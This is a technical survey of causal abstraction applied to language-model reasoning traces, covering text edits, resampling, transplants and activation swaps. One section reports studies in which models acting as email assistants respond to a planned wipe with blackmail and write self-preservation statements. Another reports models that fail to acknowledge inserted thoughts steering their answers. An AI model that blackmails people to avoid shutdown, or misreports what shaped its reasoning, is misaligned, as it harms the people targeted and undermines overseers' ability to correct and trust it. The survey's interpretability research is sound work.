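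Holding the shared part constant sometimes helps. Beckers and Halpern define two high-level variables, "X_1 or X_3" and "X_2 or X_3", that become independent once every allowed intervention fixes X_3 at 0. In Countdown, the experimenter could replace 3×7+5 with 5×7−3, which changes the candidate but keeps multiplication as the first step.

### Ways around the fixed alignment

One remedy is to rewrite every trace in a standard form, with numbered slots for the first candidate, the first value, the first verdict and so on. If the original text can be reconstructed exactly from the slots, the rewriting is what Geiger and colleagues call a bijective translation. They prove that such a translation is always an exact transformation, so every intervention on a slot corresponds to a definite intervention on the original variables. The alignment between slots and high-level variables is then fixed,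 but a parser has to decide which text belongs in which slot. This is easy for the output of the small model that Lee and colleagues trained, which wrote all its attempts in one format, but much harder for free text.

The parser should identify a variable using only the text up to that variable. Suppose it defines V_1 as the last number before the first verdict, and the experimenter changes 56 to 26. If the model continues with "sorry, 56, no", V_1 is 56 again, so the edit was not an intervention on V_1. Defining V_1 as the first result that uses all three numbers avoids this, because later text cannot change which number that is.

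An experimenter can also leave the text unchanged and let the alignment depend on the run. Gladyshev and colleagues use such an alignment in one of their proofs. Their causal model simulates a machine that moves a head along a tape, and it numbers its variables by their distance from the head. Whenever the head moves, the symbols shift to neighboring variables, so the variable that represents a given cell depends on all the earlier moves. A running total of the moves before the latest one tracks the shift. After three moves to the right, for example, the total is 2 and the variable X_3 represents cell 5. The correspondence is exact because a fixed rule computes it from the run. A rule for locating the k-th attempt can play the same role in a trace if the experimenter chooses it in advance and applies it equally to the base run, the source run and the run after the swap, since a rule adjusted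 afterwards can make almost any procedure fit.

Both remedies amount to a τ that reads the whole trace, which a τ-abstraction allows. Beckers and Halpern's rule then determines which edits count as high-level interventions. The intervention that fits the definition is to edit the trace at some point, keep everything before the edit, and let the model generate the rest. For example, suppose the experimenter changes "56" to "26" and fixes the entire text through that edit as "3+5=8, 8×7=26". Every continuation then has (3+5)×7 as its first candidate and 26 as its first value, and all later variables remain open. Strictly, this sets C_1 as well as V_1, but C_1 keeps the value it already had. Fixing only the edited token position does not count as setting V_1 to 26, because that position holds something else in other possible traces.

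In an event-indexed model of a free-form trace, some high-level interventions have no low-level counterpart. For example, no edit to the trace can set V_2 without also fixing the first attempt, because the position of the second attempt depends on the length of the first. Such a model can therefore be a τ-abstraction, but not a strong or constructive one. It describes how the language model continues from a given beginning, and experimenters can test it only with interventions that specify that beginning.

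Geiger and colleagues want interventions on two different variables to have the same result in either order, but making one edit at a time and regenerating after each violates this. If the experimenter first sets V_1 to 26 and regenerates, there may be no second candidate left to change. If they change the second candidate first and V_1 afterwards, the second regeneration overwrites the first change. To avoid this, they can choose all the changes beforehand and apply each one when the generation reaches it.

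Geiger and colleagues define distributed interventions for high-level variables that share the same low-level variables. These interventions translate the low-level variables into new coordinates, change some of the coordinates, and translate the result back. Distributed alignment search does this with a rotation. In another of their examples, a single variable holds a number whose digits behave like separate variables. An intervention can let a mechanism compute the number as usual and then overwrite one digit. If the mechanism computes 56, overwriting the tens digit with a 2 gives 26 and leaves the units digit as the mechanism computed it.

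A plan and a candidate could occupy different directions in the activations at one position, which would let an experimenter swap one without the other. A written token has no such directions, so the experimenter can only replace the whole token, which may change both variables. A variable that extends over many positions also needs coordinates that span all of them. A full rotation matrix for one layer's activations at 50 positions, with 4,096 values each, has about 42 billion entries.

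### Merging variables over time

According to Geiger and colleagues, any alignment with fixed sets can be decomposed into three operations. Marginalization drops the ignored variables. A variable merge turns each remaining group into one variable, whose value is the combination of all the values in the group. A value merge then treats some of these combinations as the same. For a trace in standard form, the experimenter could drop the activations and punctuation, merge the tokens of each candidate into one variable, and treat (3+5)×7 and 7×(3+5) as the same candidate.

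Merging values is safe only if the merged values have the same effects. Geiger and colleagues give the example of a variable X that is 0 or 1 and a variable Y = X + 2. If the high-level model merges the two values of X, it can no longer predict whether Y is 2 or 3. Which values of V_k can be merged depends on the network. If the network only compares each value with the target, "26" and "not 26" are enough. However, the model that Gandhi and colleagues observed sometimes generated text saying that a result was too high. If such a model uses the direction of the error to choose its next candidate, "too high" and "too low" have to stay separate.

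Experimenters can also merge across time. Geiger and colleagues do this with bubble sort, which on each pass swaps neighbors that are in the wrong order. The list (3, 2, 1) becomes (2, 1, 3) after one pass and (1, 2, 3) after two, and further passes leave it unchanged. Their causal model has a variable for each place in the list after each pass, plus variables for the comparisons and for the number that a pass is carrying along. They simplify it in three steps:

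1. They marginalize the comparisons and the carried numbers, so that each pass turns one list directly into the next.
2. For each place in the list, they merge the variables from all the passes into one. In the example, the value of the first place is now the endless sequence 2, 1, 1, 1, …, that of the second is 1, 2, 2, 2, …, and that of the third is 3, 3, 3, 3, ….
3. They replace each sequence with the number it settles on, which gives 1, 2 and 3.

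The second step creates loops, because the sequences for different places must together form a valid run of the algorithm and so depend on each other in both directions. The 2025 paper on temporal causal reasoning interprets loops in causal models as processes that unfold in time, in which each variable depends on the earlier values of the others. Under this interpretation, a loop is not contradictory, but we need the time steps to understand how it behaves.

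The model that remains after the third step maps an unsorted list to a sorted one. It is a correct abstraction of bubble sort, but also of any other sorting algorithm, because the merge removed the passes that distinguish bubble sort. Merging all the attempts in Countdown would similarly leave a model that maps the numbers and the target to a solution. That model fits both a network that searches and one that finds the solution immediately. Testing a claim about strategy requires a high-level model with enough steps to distinguish that strategy from the alternatives.

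Merging to a final value also assumes that there is one. With the mechanisms above, C_k is blank in every attempt after a success, so its sequence settles on "blank". The experimenter can fix this by letting the last candidate repeat forever, just as Gladyshev and colleagues keep a machine's state unchanged once it has halted. Interventions cause a more serious problem, because if every verdict is forced to be "no", the search never settles on an answer. The same can happen in processes that settle into a stable distribution instead of a single value. *Interpretable Causal Graphical Models for Equilibrium Systems with Confounding* (2026) warns that an intervention can leave such a process without an equilibrium, unless the process has a special form.

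### Observing once and intervening throughout

Even when an equilibrium exists, removing the time index can produce a misleading causal model. Janzing, Rubenstein and Schölkopf (2018), in *Structural causal models for macro-variables in time-series*, demonstrate this for a system with only two variables:

X_{t+1} = αX_t + noise

Y_{t+1} = βX_t + γY_t + noise

The noise terms are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, and α and γ lie between −1 and 1, so the values stay within a stable range. X influences Y, but not the reverse. Janzing and colleagues ask whether one can drop the time index and write Y = aX + noise, with a single number a that is correct for both observations and interventions.

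For observations, a has to be the slope one gets by regressing Y on X at the same moment, which is their covariance c divided by the variance v of X. In equilibrium, c and v are the same at every step. Multiplying the two equations and averaging removes the noise and gives:

c = αβv + αγc

Solving for c and dividing by v gives a slope of αβ/(1 − αγ).

For interventions, suppose an experimenter holds X at the value x at every step. The mean m of Y then satisfies:

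m = βx + γm

The solution is m = βx/(1 − γ), so the slope is β/(1 − γ). With α = γ = 0.5 and β = 1, the observational slope is 0.67 and the interventional slope is 2, so no single a can be correct for both.

This happens because Y accumulates past values of X. With these numbers, Y_t equals X_{t−1} + 0.5X_{t−2} + 0.25X_{t−3} and so on, plus noise. The regression uses only the current value of X. When that value is 1, the earlier values were on average 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on, which gives Y an average of 0.5 + 0.125 + 0.03 + … = 0.67. In the intervention, the experimenter has held X at 1 all along, so every earlier value was also 1, and Y averages 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2.

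Janzing and colleagues resolve the mismatch by replacing X with a weighted sum of its past values:

X_f = βX_{t−1} + βγX_{t−2} + βγ²X_{t−3} + …

Y_t = X_f + noise

(The paper swaps β and γ from its ninth equation onwards, so its printed weights look different.) The slope is now 1 for both observations and interventions. Holding X at x makes X_f equal to 2x in the example, and Y then averages 2x. Observing that X_f is 2x gives the same prediction, because the remaining noise is independent of X. Two schedules of interventions on X also have the same effect on Y_t whenever they produce the same X_f. Janzing and colleagues show that any weighted average of Y over time has a matching average of X with these properties. The weights depend on how quickly the past's effect on Y fades, so an average over an arbitrary window would generally not work.

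Later work keeps the timeless variables but allows the causal model to contain loops and correlated noise terms. *A Practical Approach to Causal Inference over Time* (2024) proves that a linear model of this kind can reproduce both the observational and the interventional distributions, at equilibrium, of stable vector autoregressions, which extend the system above to any number of variables. In the example of Janzing and colleagues, a slope of 2 combined with noise that is negatively correlated with X yields both the interventional slope of 2 and the observational slope of 0.67. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (Beretta, 2026) extends this approach to continuous time and describes ordinary causal models as compressed representations of a process in time. These results describe how a system settles in the long run, not the intermediate steps that make up a strategy.

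### What carries over to reasoning traces

The same mismatch can easily arise in experiments on reasoning models. Suppose an experimenter measures an activation pattern associated with doubt at one token and finds how strongly it predicts later backtracking. The experimenter then adds the pattern at every token and measures how much backtracking increases. A disagreement between the two results would not show that the pattern plays no causal role, because the corresponding numbers in the two-variable system differ by a factor of three even though both measurements are correct.

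The problem remains even when we intervene at a single moment. In the system above, observing that X is 1 predicts an average of 1.33 for Y at the next step, but setting X to 1 once gives an average of 1. The averages differ because an observed high value suggests that earlier values were high too, and these also raised Y. Likewise, a model that shows doubt at one token has probably written something doubtful before it, which can also cause backtracking.

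The formula for the weights does not apply to reasoning traces because it assumes a linear system with constant coefficients and a long past, in which Y never affects X. A trace starts from a prompt and ends with an answer, and in Countdown each verdict influences the next candidate. The effect of an attempt also depends on its content, which a weighted sum of past activations may not capture.

The property that made X_f a usable variable still applies to text. A summary of part of a trace works as a causal variable if different texts with the same summary have the same effect on what follows. To test the plan "multiply first", experimenters could start one set of traces with "3×7−5=16, no" and another with "5×7−3=32, no", generate many continuations of each, and count how often the next candidate also begins with a product. If the rates differ, the plan alone does not determine how the next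 attempt begins. To test a simpler summary, the number of failed attempts, they could write the same two failed attempts in both orders and compare how often the model gives up afterwards. If the order matters, the high-level model must represent the attempts themselves, not just their number.

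## Interventions on the written reasoning

The simplest way to intervene on a reasoning trace is to edit its text. This needs no access to the network's activations, and the experimenter can read exactly what has changed. *Project Ariadne* (2026), a framework for auditing AI agents, writes such an edit as do(s_k = s′_k). Step k takes the new value s′_k, the earlier steps stay unchanged, and the model regenerates all the later steps.

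### What each edit sets

The Countdown trace was "3+5=8, 8×7=56, no; 3×7=21, 21+5=26, yes", with the target 26. Its procedure has a candidate C_k, a value V_k, a verdict F_k and a plan P_k (add first or multiply first) for each attempt, plus an answer A. The common operations on text set different parts of this procedure:

| Operation | Example | What it sets | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
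| Replace a value | change "56" to "26" and regenerate | V_1 = 26 | F_1 and everything later |
| Insert a sentence | add "I should multiply first" after "no" and regenerate | P_2 = "multiply first" | C_2 and everything later |
| Remove a sentence | delete "no" but keep the later text | F_1 = blank | nothing |
| Truncate | stop after the first "no" and add "The answer is" | all later attempts = blank | A |
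| Transplant | put "3+5=8, 8×7=56, no" after a prompt with the target 56 | C_1, V_1 and F_1 = their values in the other run | C_2 and everything later |
| Resample | keep "3+5=8, 8×7=56" and generate the rest again | nothing new | F_1 and everything later |

If the experimenter deletes "no" and lets the model continue from there, the model can write "no" again, leaving the procedure unchanged. Keeping the later text prevents this but holds all later variables at their old values, so the experimenter can measure only how probable the kept text has become.

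Truncation forces the model to answer before any candidate has passed the procedure's check. The procedure has no answer at that point, so it doesn't predict what the model will say. The model's answer can still reveal how much of the solution the model has worked out so far.

Resampling replaces the sampling noise after a certain point rather than setting a variable to a chosen value. The experimenter then sorts the new traces by what the model wrote at that point.

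### Many wordings, one value

The texts "8×7=56", "8 times 7 is 56" and "that comes to fifty-six" all give V_1 the value 56. Because the translation τ from low-level to high-level states maps many texts to one value, "set V_1 to 26" corresponds to a class of edits. The procedure predicts the same result for every edit in the class. If the model stops after "8×7=26" but recalculates after "that comes to twenty-six", then V_1 omits some feature of the text that affects the model's behavior.

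An experimenter needs more than one wording to tell whether an edit's effect comes from the value or from how it is written. They can write the same value in several ways and compare the results, or include a placebo edit, which changes the wording but not the value and should have no effect. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (Pan and Pan, 2026) uses a placebo of this kind, but applies it to the problem rather than the model's trace.

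### Edits with a predicted answer

Causal abstraction requires a prediction for each intervention. *Causal Abstraction for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Arithmetic Word Problems* (Tan, 2023) was the first study to apply causal abstraction to written reasoning. Tan prompted three language models, which predate today's reasoning models, to think step by step about grade-school problems.

One problem describes a raspberry bush with 6 clusters of 20 fruit and 67 individual fruit. PaLM Bison, a Google model, wrote that there were 6 * 20 = 120 raspberries in the clusters and 120 + 67 = 187 in total. This suggests a causal model with three inputs, an intermediate variable for the fruit in clusters, and an output. Tan changed 120 to 206, cut off the rest of the trace and let PaLM Bison continue. The causal model predicts 206 + 67 = 273, and PaLM Bison gave the same answer, which is unlikely to be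 a coincidence because the number is so specific.

Tan built causal models for 27 problems and made between 1,323 and 1,403 edits per language model, up to 10 for each variable. Greedy decoding removed sampling noise. Tan changed inputs by editing the question and letting the model write a new trace, so only the edits to intermediate values test whether the model uses what it has written.

| Model | Accuracy on the full test set | Predicted answer after editing the question | Predicted answer after editing the trace |
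|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 77.4% | 94.8% | 60.3% |
| Cohere Command | 31.7% | 66.5% | 66.3% |
| PaLM Bison | 65.9% | 81.1% | 80.3% |

GPT-3.5 was the most accurate of the three but had the lowest success rate for edits to the trace. It often continued as if the edited value were not there, and sometimes it pointed out a mistake and restored the right number. Every edit introduces an arithmetic error, such as 6 * 20 = 206, so a model that detects the error and works around it fails the test. Its 60.3% success rate therefore measures how well GPT-3.5 fits a procedure that never checks its work. Some of the failures would count as matches if the procedure included a checking step.

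Tan's choice of problems may have raised all three rates. From a sample of 100, Tan kept only the 27 for which every model had written a fully correct trace. Pan and Pan derive the effect of a similar restriction. Let C be 1 if a model solves the original problem and 0 otherwise, and let A be 1 if it gives the predicted answer after the edit. The success rate among solved problems is E[AC]/E[C], where E denotes the average over all problems. Subtracting the overall rate E[A] gives the bias:

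bias = E[AC]/E[C] − E[A] = Cov(A, C)/E[C]

The bias is positive whenever a model is more likely to respond correctly to the edit on problems it solves. Pan and Pan tested this on arithmetic problems by changing an intermediate value in the task itself. GLM-5.3 gave the predicted answer for 50.7% of 1,000 problems, but for 58.1% of those it had originally solved, which implies a rate of about 43% for the others. Three other models also had positive gaps, of 1.6 to 6.0 percentage points, though two were too small to distinguish from chance.

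Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, avoided having to infer a model's procedure by training it to follow a known one. They fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model to multiply numbers by writing out each digit, carry and partial result. They then replaced one number in its trace, cut off everything after it, and compared the model's final answer with that of a simulation of the algorithm. In one example, changing a carry from 2 to 4 changed the model's answer to 8493 × 7 from 59451 to 59471, the result the algorithm gives with that carry.

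For products of two four-digit numbers, 7,383 of 9,999 edits (74%) gave the predicted answer. Some edits were easy tests because they changed the final result, which the model only had to copy. Of the 2,616 failures, 1,291 were what Zhu and colleagues call shortcut errors. For example, they changed a carry from 0 to 9 while the model was multiplying 7967 by 1000. The next digit changed as expected, but the model still wrote the original product. The model seems to copy a number when multiplying it by 1 instead of assembling the result from the digits.

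With a shortcut of this kind, the digits do not affect the partial result for certain inputs. A high-level model could include this as an exception, much as Pîslar and colleagues used different procedures for different inputs. If that model predicted every shortcut error and kept all the existing matches, its score would be 87%. The experimenter would then have to test the exception on new edits.

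Zhu and colleagues also trained the model to find the path through a grid of numbers with the largest sum, moving only right or down. The model fills in a table in which each entry is the larger of the entries above and to the left, plus the number in the matching grid cell. The success rate was higher than for multiplication, but some edits in this task should not change the answer. In one of their examples, the last comparison is between 430 and 453, and the final grid cell contains 45, so the answer is 453 + 45 = 498. Changing 430 to 410 should leave the answer at 498, so a model that ignores the edit also passes. Changing it to 470 should give 515, which a model can get only by using the edited value. Zhu and colleagues chose the entries at random, so their success rate probably includes both kinds of edit.

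*Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane, 2026) tests whether editing a stated reasoning step changes a model's answer as predicted. The prompt contains facts about made-up names, and the model has to follow a chain of two to six facts to reach the answer. After the model states the result of a step, the experimenters replace it with another name that leads through the remaining facts to a different answer. This study too used only runs in which the model had originally answered correctly. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, gave the predicted answer after 88.2% of 873 edits, and the smaller Qwen3-1.7B after 67.6%. When the experimenters instead swapped Qwen3-4B's activations at the same steps and left the text unchanged, the rate fell to 76.9%, so a successful text edit does not guarantee that a matching activation edit will succeed.

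In all these tasks, the experimenters knew the procedure or could read it from the trace. Reasoning models produce much longer traces, and most sentences in them do not state a value that an experimenter could replace.

### Measuring importance by resampling

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) investigated which sentences in a long reasoning trace affect the answer. They studied R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a smaller model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. They chose 10 mathematics problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect trace for each. The traces averaged 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens.

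For each sentence S_i, they generated 100 rollouts (sampled continuations) from just before it and 100 from just after it. In the first group, the model writes some other sentence T_i in place of S_i, or the same one again. They kept only the rollouts in which T_i had a different meaning and compared the answers:

importance(S_i) = D_KL[p(answer with T_i) ‖ p(answer with S_i)]

D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is the sum, over all possible answers, of the answer's probability given T_i times the logarithm of the ratio of its two probabilities. The divergence is 0 if the sentence makes no difference. Both groups continue from the same earlier text, so an earlier mistake or doubt cannot explain a difference between them, as it could if one only observed which sentences precede which answers.

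Bogdan and colleagues used an embedding model to decide whether two sentences differed in meaning. The model converts each sentence into a list of numbers, and similar sentences get similar lists. They counted a pair as different if its similarity was below the median for the dataset. This is a crude way to translate text into values, because "8×7=56" and "8×7=26" may well count as the same sentence, although they give V_1 different values and lead to different verdicts.

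Sentences that state a plan or express uncertainty, including those that backtrack, had higher importance on average than sentences that recall facts or calculate. In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. It was heading for the wrong answer, 20, until it proposed in its thirteenth sentence to convert the number to decimal first. The share of rollouts with the correct answer, 19, then rose sharply.

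Bogdan and colleagues also tried truncation, stopping the model after each sentence and making it answer immediately, 100 times per sentence. By this measure, the calculations had the largest effects. The thirteenth sentence of the binary problem, where the model proposed a conversion, seemed unimportant because the model had not yet done the conversion when it had to answer.

Under the high-level model, the two methods may disagree because resampling can change a variable only if the sampling noise affects it. A plan is a choice, so new noise often produces a different one. The value of 8×7 follows from the candidate, so a competent model writes 56 almost every time, or postpones the calculation and writes 56 a few sentences later. Resampling therefore hardly ever changes the result of a calculation, while the edits by Zhu and colleagues did so every time. For this reason, the low importance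 of calculations under resampling doesn't show that their results are unimportant.

### Why importance is not yet abstraction

An importance score measures how much the answers changed, but not whether they changed as a procedure predicts. Suppose a problem has two possible answers. One sentence raises the share of correct answers from 20% to 50%, and another lowers it from 80% to 50%. Both sentences have an importance of 0.19, although they have opposite effects.

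In the Countdown example, suppose changing the first result from 56 to 26 makes one model answer (3+5)×7 in 60 of 100 rollouts. In another model, the same edit leads to arithmetic confusion and the answer 3+5+7 in 60 of 100 rollouts. If both models otherwise give the correct answer, the edited sentence is equally important in both. But only the first model behaves as "stop when the value equals the target" predicts. Under causal abstraction, the first model would score 60% and the second 0%.

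Bogdan and colleagues also define a measure that is closer to a test of a mechanism: the probability that a particular later sentence appears when S_i is present, minus the probability that it appears when T_i replaces S_i. If the model follows a procedure in which a failed check leads to a new candidate, the measure should be positive for the verdict "no" and the candidate that follows it. To use the measure as a test, the experimenter would have to list such predictions before looking at the results, including which pairs of sentences should have no effect on each other.

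### On-policy and off-policy text

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) call an intervention on-policy if the model could plausibly have written the new text at that point. Sentences written by a person, or copied from another model or a different context, are off-policy. They obtain on-policy text with a given meaning by sampling many continuations from the same point and selecting those that express it.

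They compared the two kinds of text in a scenario where a model acts as a company's email assistant. It learns that an executive is about to wipe it and that he is having an affair, and some models respond with blackmail. The experimenters inserted sentences that express doubt, raise ethical concerns or suggest alternatives, and then examined the text around each insertion. They repeated the test for a whistleblowing scenario and for mathematics problems:

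| Setting | Inserted text | No effect | Acknowledged, same plan | Plan changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail | handwritten | 24.5% | 10.7% | 64.7% |
| Blackmail | resampled | 11.4% | 21.1% | 67.4% |
| Whistleblowing | handwritten | 14.0% | 7.5% | 78.5% |
| Whistleblowing | resampled | 7.1% | 5.5% | 87.4% |
| Mathematics | handwritten | 9.2% | 26.2% | 64.7% |
| Mathematics | resampled | 32.3% | 12.6% | 55.1% |

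In the blackmail scenario, the models ignored handwritten sentences about twice as often as resampled ones. But both kinds changed the plan at nearly the same rate, and most of the difference came from the models acknowledging resampled sentences more often and then carrying on as before. The final decisions differed more, with handwritten sentences barely changing the rate of blackmail and some resampled ones eliminating it. In mathematics, the models ignored resampled sentences far more often than handwritten ones. Macar and colleagues suggest that corrections in mathematics depend less on their context.

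The handwritten and resampled texts can also differ in content, which weakens the comparison. One handwritten expression of doubt was "Actually, I'm not sure about this." A resampled one was "However, that's speculative", right after a speculative idea about who might have the executive's passcode. Both express doubt, but the second is about a particular idea. The resampled text may have a stronger effect because it fits the model's own writing better, because its content is more specific, or both. In any of these cases, "doubt" is too coarse to serve as one value of a high-level variable.

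Off-policy text can also have very large effects. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked three reasoning models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. They inserted a thought they had written themselves into the trace, with an instruction to leave out an item the model would normally include. Some thoughts gave a plausible reason, such as that pseudoscientific groups had misused Einstein's name, and others gave an extreme one, such as hatred of humans. The study covered 50 questions and 45,000 answers, 15,000 of which had no inserted thought.

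| Model | Names the item, no insertion | Plausible reason | Extreme reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% | 43.6% | 26.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 7.1% | 8.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 13.9% | 7.8% |

These edits do come with a prediction, since a procedure that follows the plan in its trace should leave the item out. The models left it out in 56% to 93% of the answers. However, the thoughts were direct instructions, while the sentences in the blackmail scenario only expressed doubts or questions. The results show that text in the trace can control the answer, but not that a model normally chooses its list by writing such plans, since these models would rarely write that they hate humans.

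In a case study by Hao and colleagues, a model attributed an instruction to the user when it appeared in the user's prompt, but treated the same instruction as its own decision when it appeared in the trace. Asking the models afterwards was a poor substitute for intervening, because they acknowledged the influence of an inserted extreme reason in only 1% to 18% of cases, depending on the model.

Using only on-policy text would rule out some interventions that causal abstraction needs. A model may generate many candidates, so on-policy text can set C_1 to any of them. But if the model writes "8×7=26" once in 10,000 attempts, the experimenter would need about 10,000 samples to set V_1 to 26 with on-policy text. Handwritten edits are often the only practical way to change variables that follow almost deterministically from earlier ones.

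### One variable with several written copies

A model that loses a sentence may write the same idea again later. Macar and colleagues measure this with a resilience score:

1. They resample the trace from the position of the target sentence.
2. They search the new text for the sentence most similar to the target.
3. If the similarity exceeds a threshold, they resample from that sentence and repeat the search.
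4. The score is the number of rounds before the idea stops coming back.

They applied this to four reasoning models in the blackmail scenario, with 20 traces per model and 100 rollouts per sentence. Statements about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", disappeared after about one to four rounds, sooner than any other type of sentence.

In a high-level model, a recurring plan is one variable with several written copies. Deleting the first copy doesn't set the variable to "no plan", because the prompt and the rest of the trace can restore the plan. The experimenter also has to keep out every later copy, which corresponds to setting P_k at every step instead of only at the first.

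When Macar and colleagues replaced each sentence only once, all types of sentence seemed about equally important. Sentences that form a plan stood out when they compared the original traces with rollouts from which a sentence's idea had disappeared completely, while sentences about self-preservation had a divergence of only about 0.001 to 0.003. This comparison leaves out rollouts in which the idea never went away, so it may understate the role of the most persistent plans.

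Copies also cause trouble for methods that leave the later text in place. Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, presented such a method, AttriCoT, at a workshop of the machine learning conference ICML. It divides the prompt and the trace into units, such as sentences, and fits a structural causal model to them. For each unit t of the trace, the equation is:

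log-probability of unit t = γ_t + Σ β_{j,t} · I_j + noise

The sum runs over all earlier units j. I_j is 1 if unit j is present and 0 if the experimenter has removed it, and β_{j,t} is the importance of unit j for unit t. AttriCoT removes one unit at a time and runs the network over the remaining text. Without the optional penalty on large coefficients, β_{j,t} is the drop in the average log-probability per token of unit t when unit j is removed. The method generates no new text, so a trace with 150 units needs only about 150 runs.

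Wei and colleagues tested the scores by removing the units ranked as most important and measuring how much less probable the later text became. Across four reasoning models and five datasets, AttriCoT almost always identified more influential units than the alternatives. These included a method from *Thought Anchors* that hides sentences from the network's attention.

Suppose a trace states the same plan twice, and either statement alone makes the next step likely. Removing one copy changes little, so each copy scores near 0, although removing both would have a large effect. Wei and colleagues also tried removing random pairs of units, which improved the scores slightly. But a linear equation adds up separate contributions, so it cannot represent a case where either copy is enough.

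AttriCoT also differs from causal abstraction in that the variables in its causal model record whether a sentence is present, not what value the sentence gives to a step in a procedure. It estimates the model's equations from the trace instead of predicting them. A high score from "no" to "3×7=21" shows that the verdict makes the next candidate more likely, but not that a "yes" in the same place would end the search.

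### Transplanting a partial trace

Transplants are the closest textual equivalent of an interchange intervention, because the new values come from a real run on another prompt. Macar and colleagues used them to study how hints affect reasoning. They gave R1-Distill-Qwen-14B multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favors a certain wrong answer. They selected 40 questions for which the hint raised the share of responses giving that answer by at least 10 percentage points. For each question, they chose a trace that gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

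They then placed the first sentence of the trace after the question without the hint and generated 100 continuations. They repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on. In the high-level model, this sets the hint to "absent" and the reasoning so far to the values it took when the hint was present, so any remaining effect of the hint must pass through the text.

The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually over the trace, without a jump at any single sentence. Macar and colleagues conclude that the hint nudges many small decisions. The result counts against a procedure in which the hint acts only at the end and the text has no influence. But it is weaker evidence for nudging than it seems, because Macar and colleagues selected traces that ended in the hinted answer. A trace that reached the same answer without a hint would also tend to make that answer more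 likely as more of it was transplanted. Comparing the two kinds of trace would show what the hint adds. In a separate comparison of this kind, the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often in traces with a hint, which suggests that the hint makes the model less likely to reconsider.

A transplant can also test a specific procedure. In a Countdown puzzle with the numbers 3, 5 and 7 and the target 56, the experimenter can insert "3+5=8, 8×7=56, no" from a run where the target was 26. If the written verdict controls the search, the model will propose a second candidate even though the first was correct. If the model compares the written value with the target again, it will return to (3+5)×7. A model that ignores the transplanted text and solves the puzzle from the prompt will also answer (3+5)×7. To separate the last two cases, the experimenter can change the written value to 54 and keep the verdict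 "no". A model that relies on the written value should then not return to the first candidate, while a model that works from the prompt will still answer (3+5)×7.

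## Interventions on activations during generation

To test whether the network also carries a value in its activations, separately from the written tokens, experimenters swap activations while the model generates, leaving the text of the trace unchanged. Editing the text changes the model's input but cannot show whether the activations carry the value separately.

### Swapping a verdict

In the Countdown trace "3+5=8, 8×7=56, no; 3×7=21, 21+5=26, yes", the numbers are 3, 5 and 7 and the target is 26. The network computes the probabilities for the first verdict, F_1, while it processes the comma after 56, so that comma is a natural place to look for F_1. Let the source be a puzzle with the same numbers and the target 56, for which the model writes "3+5=8, 8×7=56, yes". If the network has 32 layers, one swap might go like this:

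1. Run the source as far as the comma and record the activations there at layer 20.
2. Run the base as far as its own comma.
3. Replace the base activations at the comma and layer 20 with the recorded ones. The experimenter can copy the whole vector or only a subspace, such as one found by distributed alignment search.
4. Let layers 21 to 32 finish the pass, draw the next token, and continue generating until the model answers.
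5. Compare the result with the procedure. With F_1 set to "yes", it predicts that the model will write "yes", propose no second candidate and answer (3+5)×7.

Even if the model does all this, the comma may not hold a verdict. The two puzzles have different targets, so the copied vector may carry the target 56. The upper layers would then compare 56 with 56 and also produce "yes". A source with other numbers helps, such as 2, 4 and 6 with the target 36, for which the model writes "2+4=6, 6×6=36, yes":

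| What the copied vector carries | Next token, source with target 56 | Next token, source with target 36 |
|---|---|---|
| the verdict | yes | yes |
| the target | yes | no |
| the value of the attempt | no | no |

A vector that carries both the value and the target would still give "yes" with either source. To rule that out, the experimenter has to try later layers or smaller subspaces.

### A patched "yes" beside a written "no"

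In the swap above, the patch comes before the verdict, so the model can write a "yes" that agrees with its patched state. If the patch instead comes one token later, at the "no" itself, and uses the activations from the source's "yes", the "no" stays in the text. At all later positions, layers 1 to 20 attend to that token's original activations, while layers 21 to 32 attend to the patched ones.

The model might stop and answer (3+5)×7, which would suggest that later passes read the verdict from the upper layers. It might go on to 3×7, either because later passes rely on the written token or because the copied vector does not encode the verdict. Or it might write "yes, wait, 56 is not 26", which would suggest a second check.

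The Countdown procedure cannot predict which of these will happen, because it has one variable for a verdict that the network stores in two places. We can fix this by splitting F_1 into a written verdict and an internal one, and stating which controls the next candidate. The experimenter can then change the token alone, the activations alone, or both. The choice can affect the result, as it did when Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane compared text edits with activation swaps. *SCIT* (2026) makes a similar comparison for models that reason in vectors instead of words, by swapping the stored activations of earlier steps, the current activations, or both.

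The contradiction disappears if the text is the same in both runs. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) studies models that process a row of meaningless dots before they answer. One task was a system of equations with an unknown y, followed by 100 dots. For 409 pairs of problems that differed in y, the experimenters copied only the stored activations at the dots from one run (the source) to the other. The answer changed in 34.7% of cases, but it became the source's answer, which is what counts as a match under causal abstraction, in only 6.4%. The swap also moved the source's answer up by hundreds of ranks among the possible outputs, so the model clearly uses what it computes at the dots, but the hypothesis "the dots hold y" predicts the actual output poorly.

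### Pairing positions in two traces

Two reasoning traces rarely line up position by position, and it is easy to pair the wrong positions even in short texts. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) found that the released code of CausalGym, a benchmark for interventions on language models, had swapped the token positions of the base and source sentences. As a result, the code could read the wrong tokens on 19 of the benchmark's 29 tasks. The error made no difference on the other 10 because their two sentences always have the same number of tokens up to the end of the relevant region.

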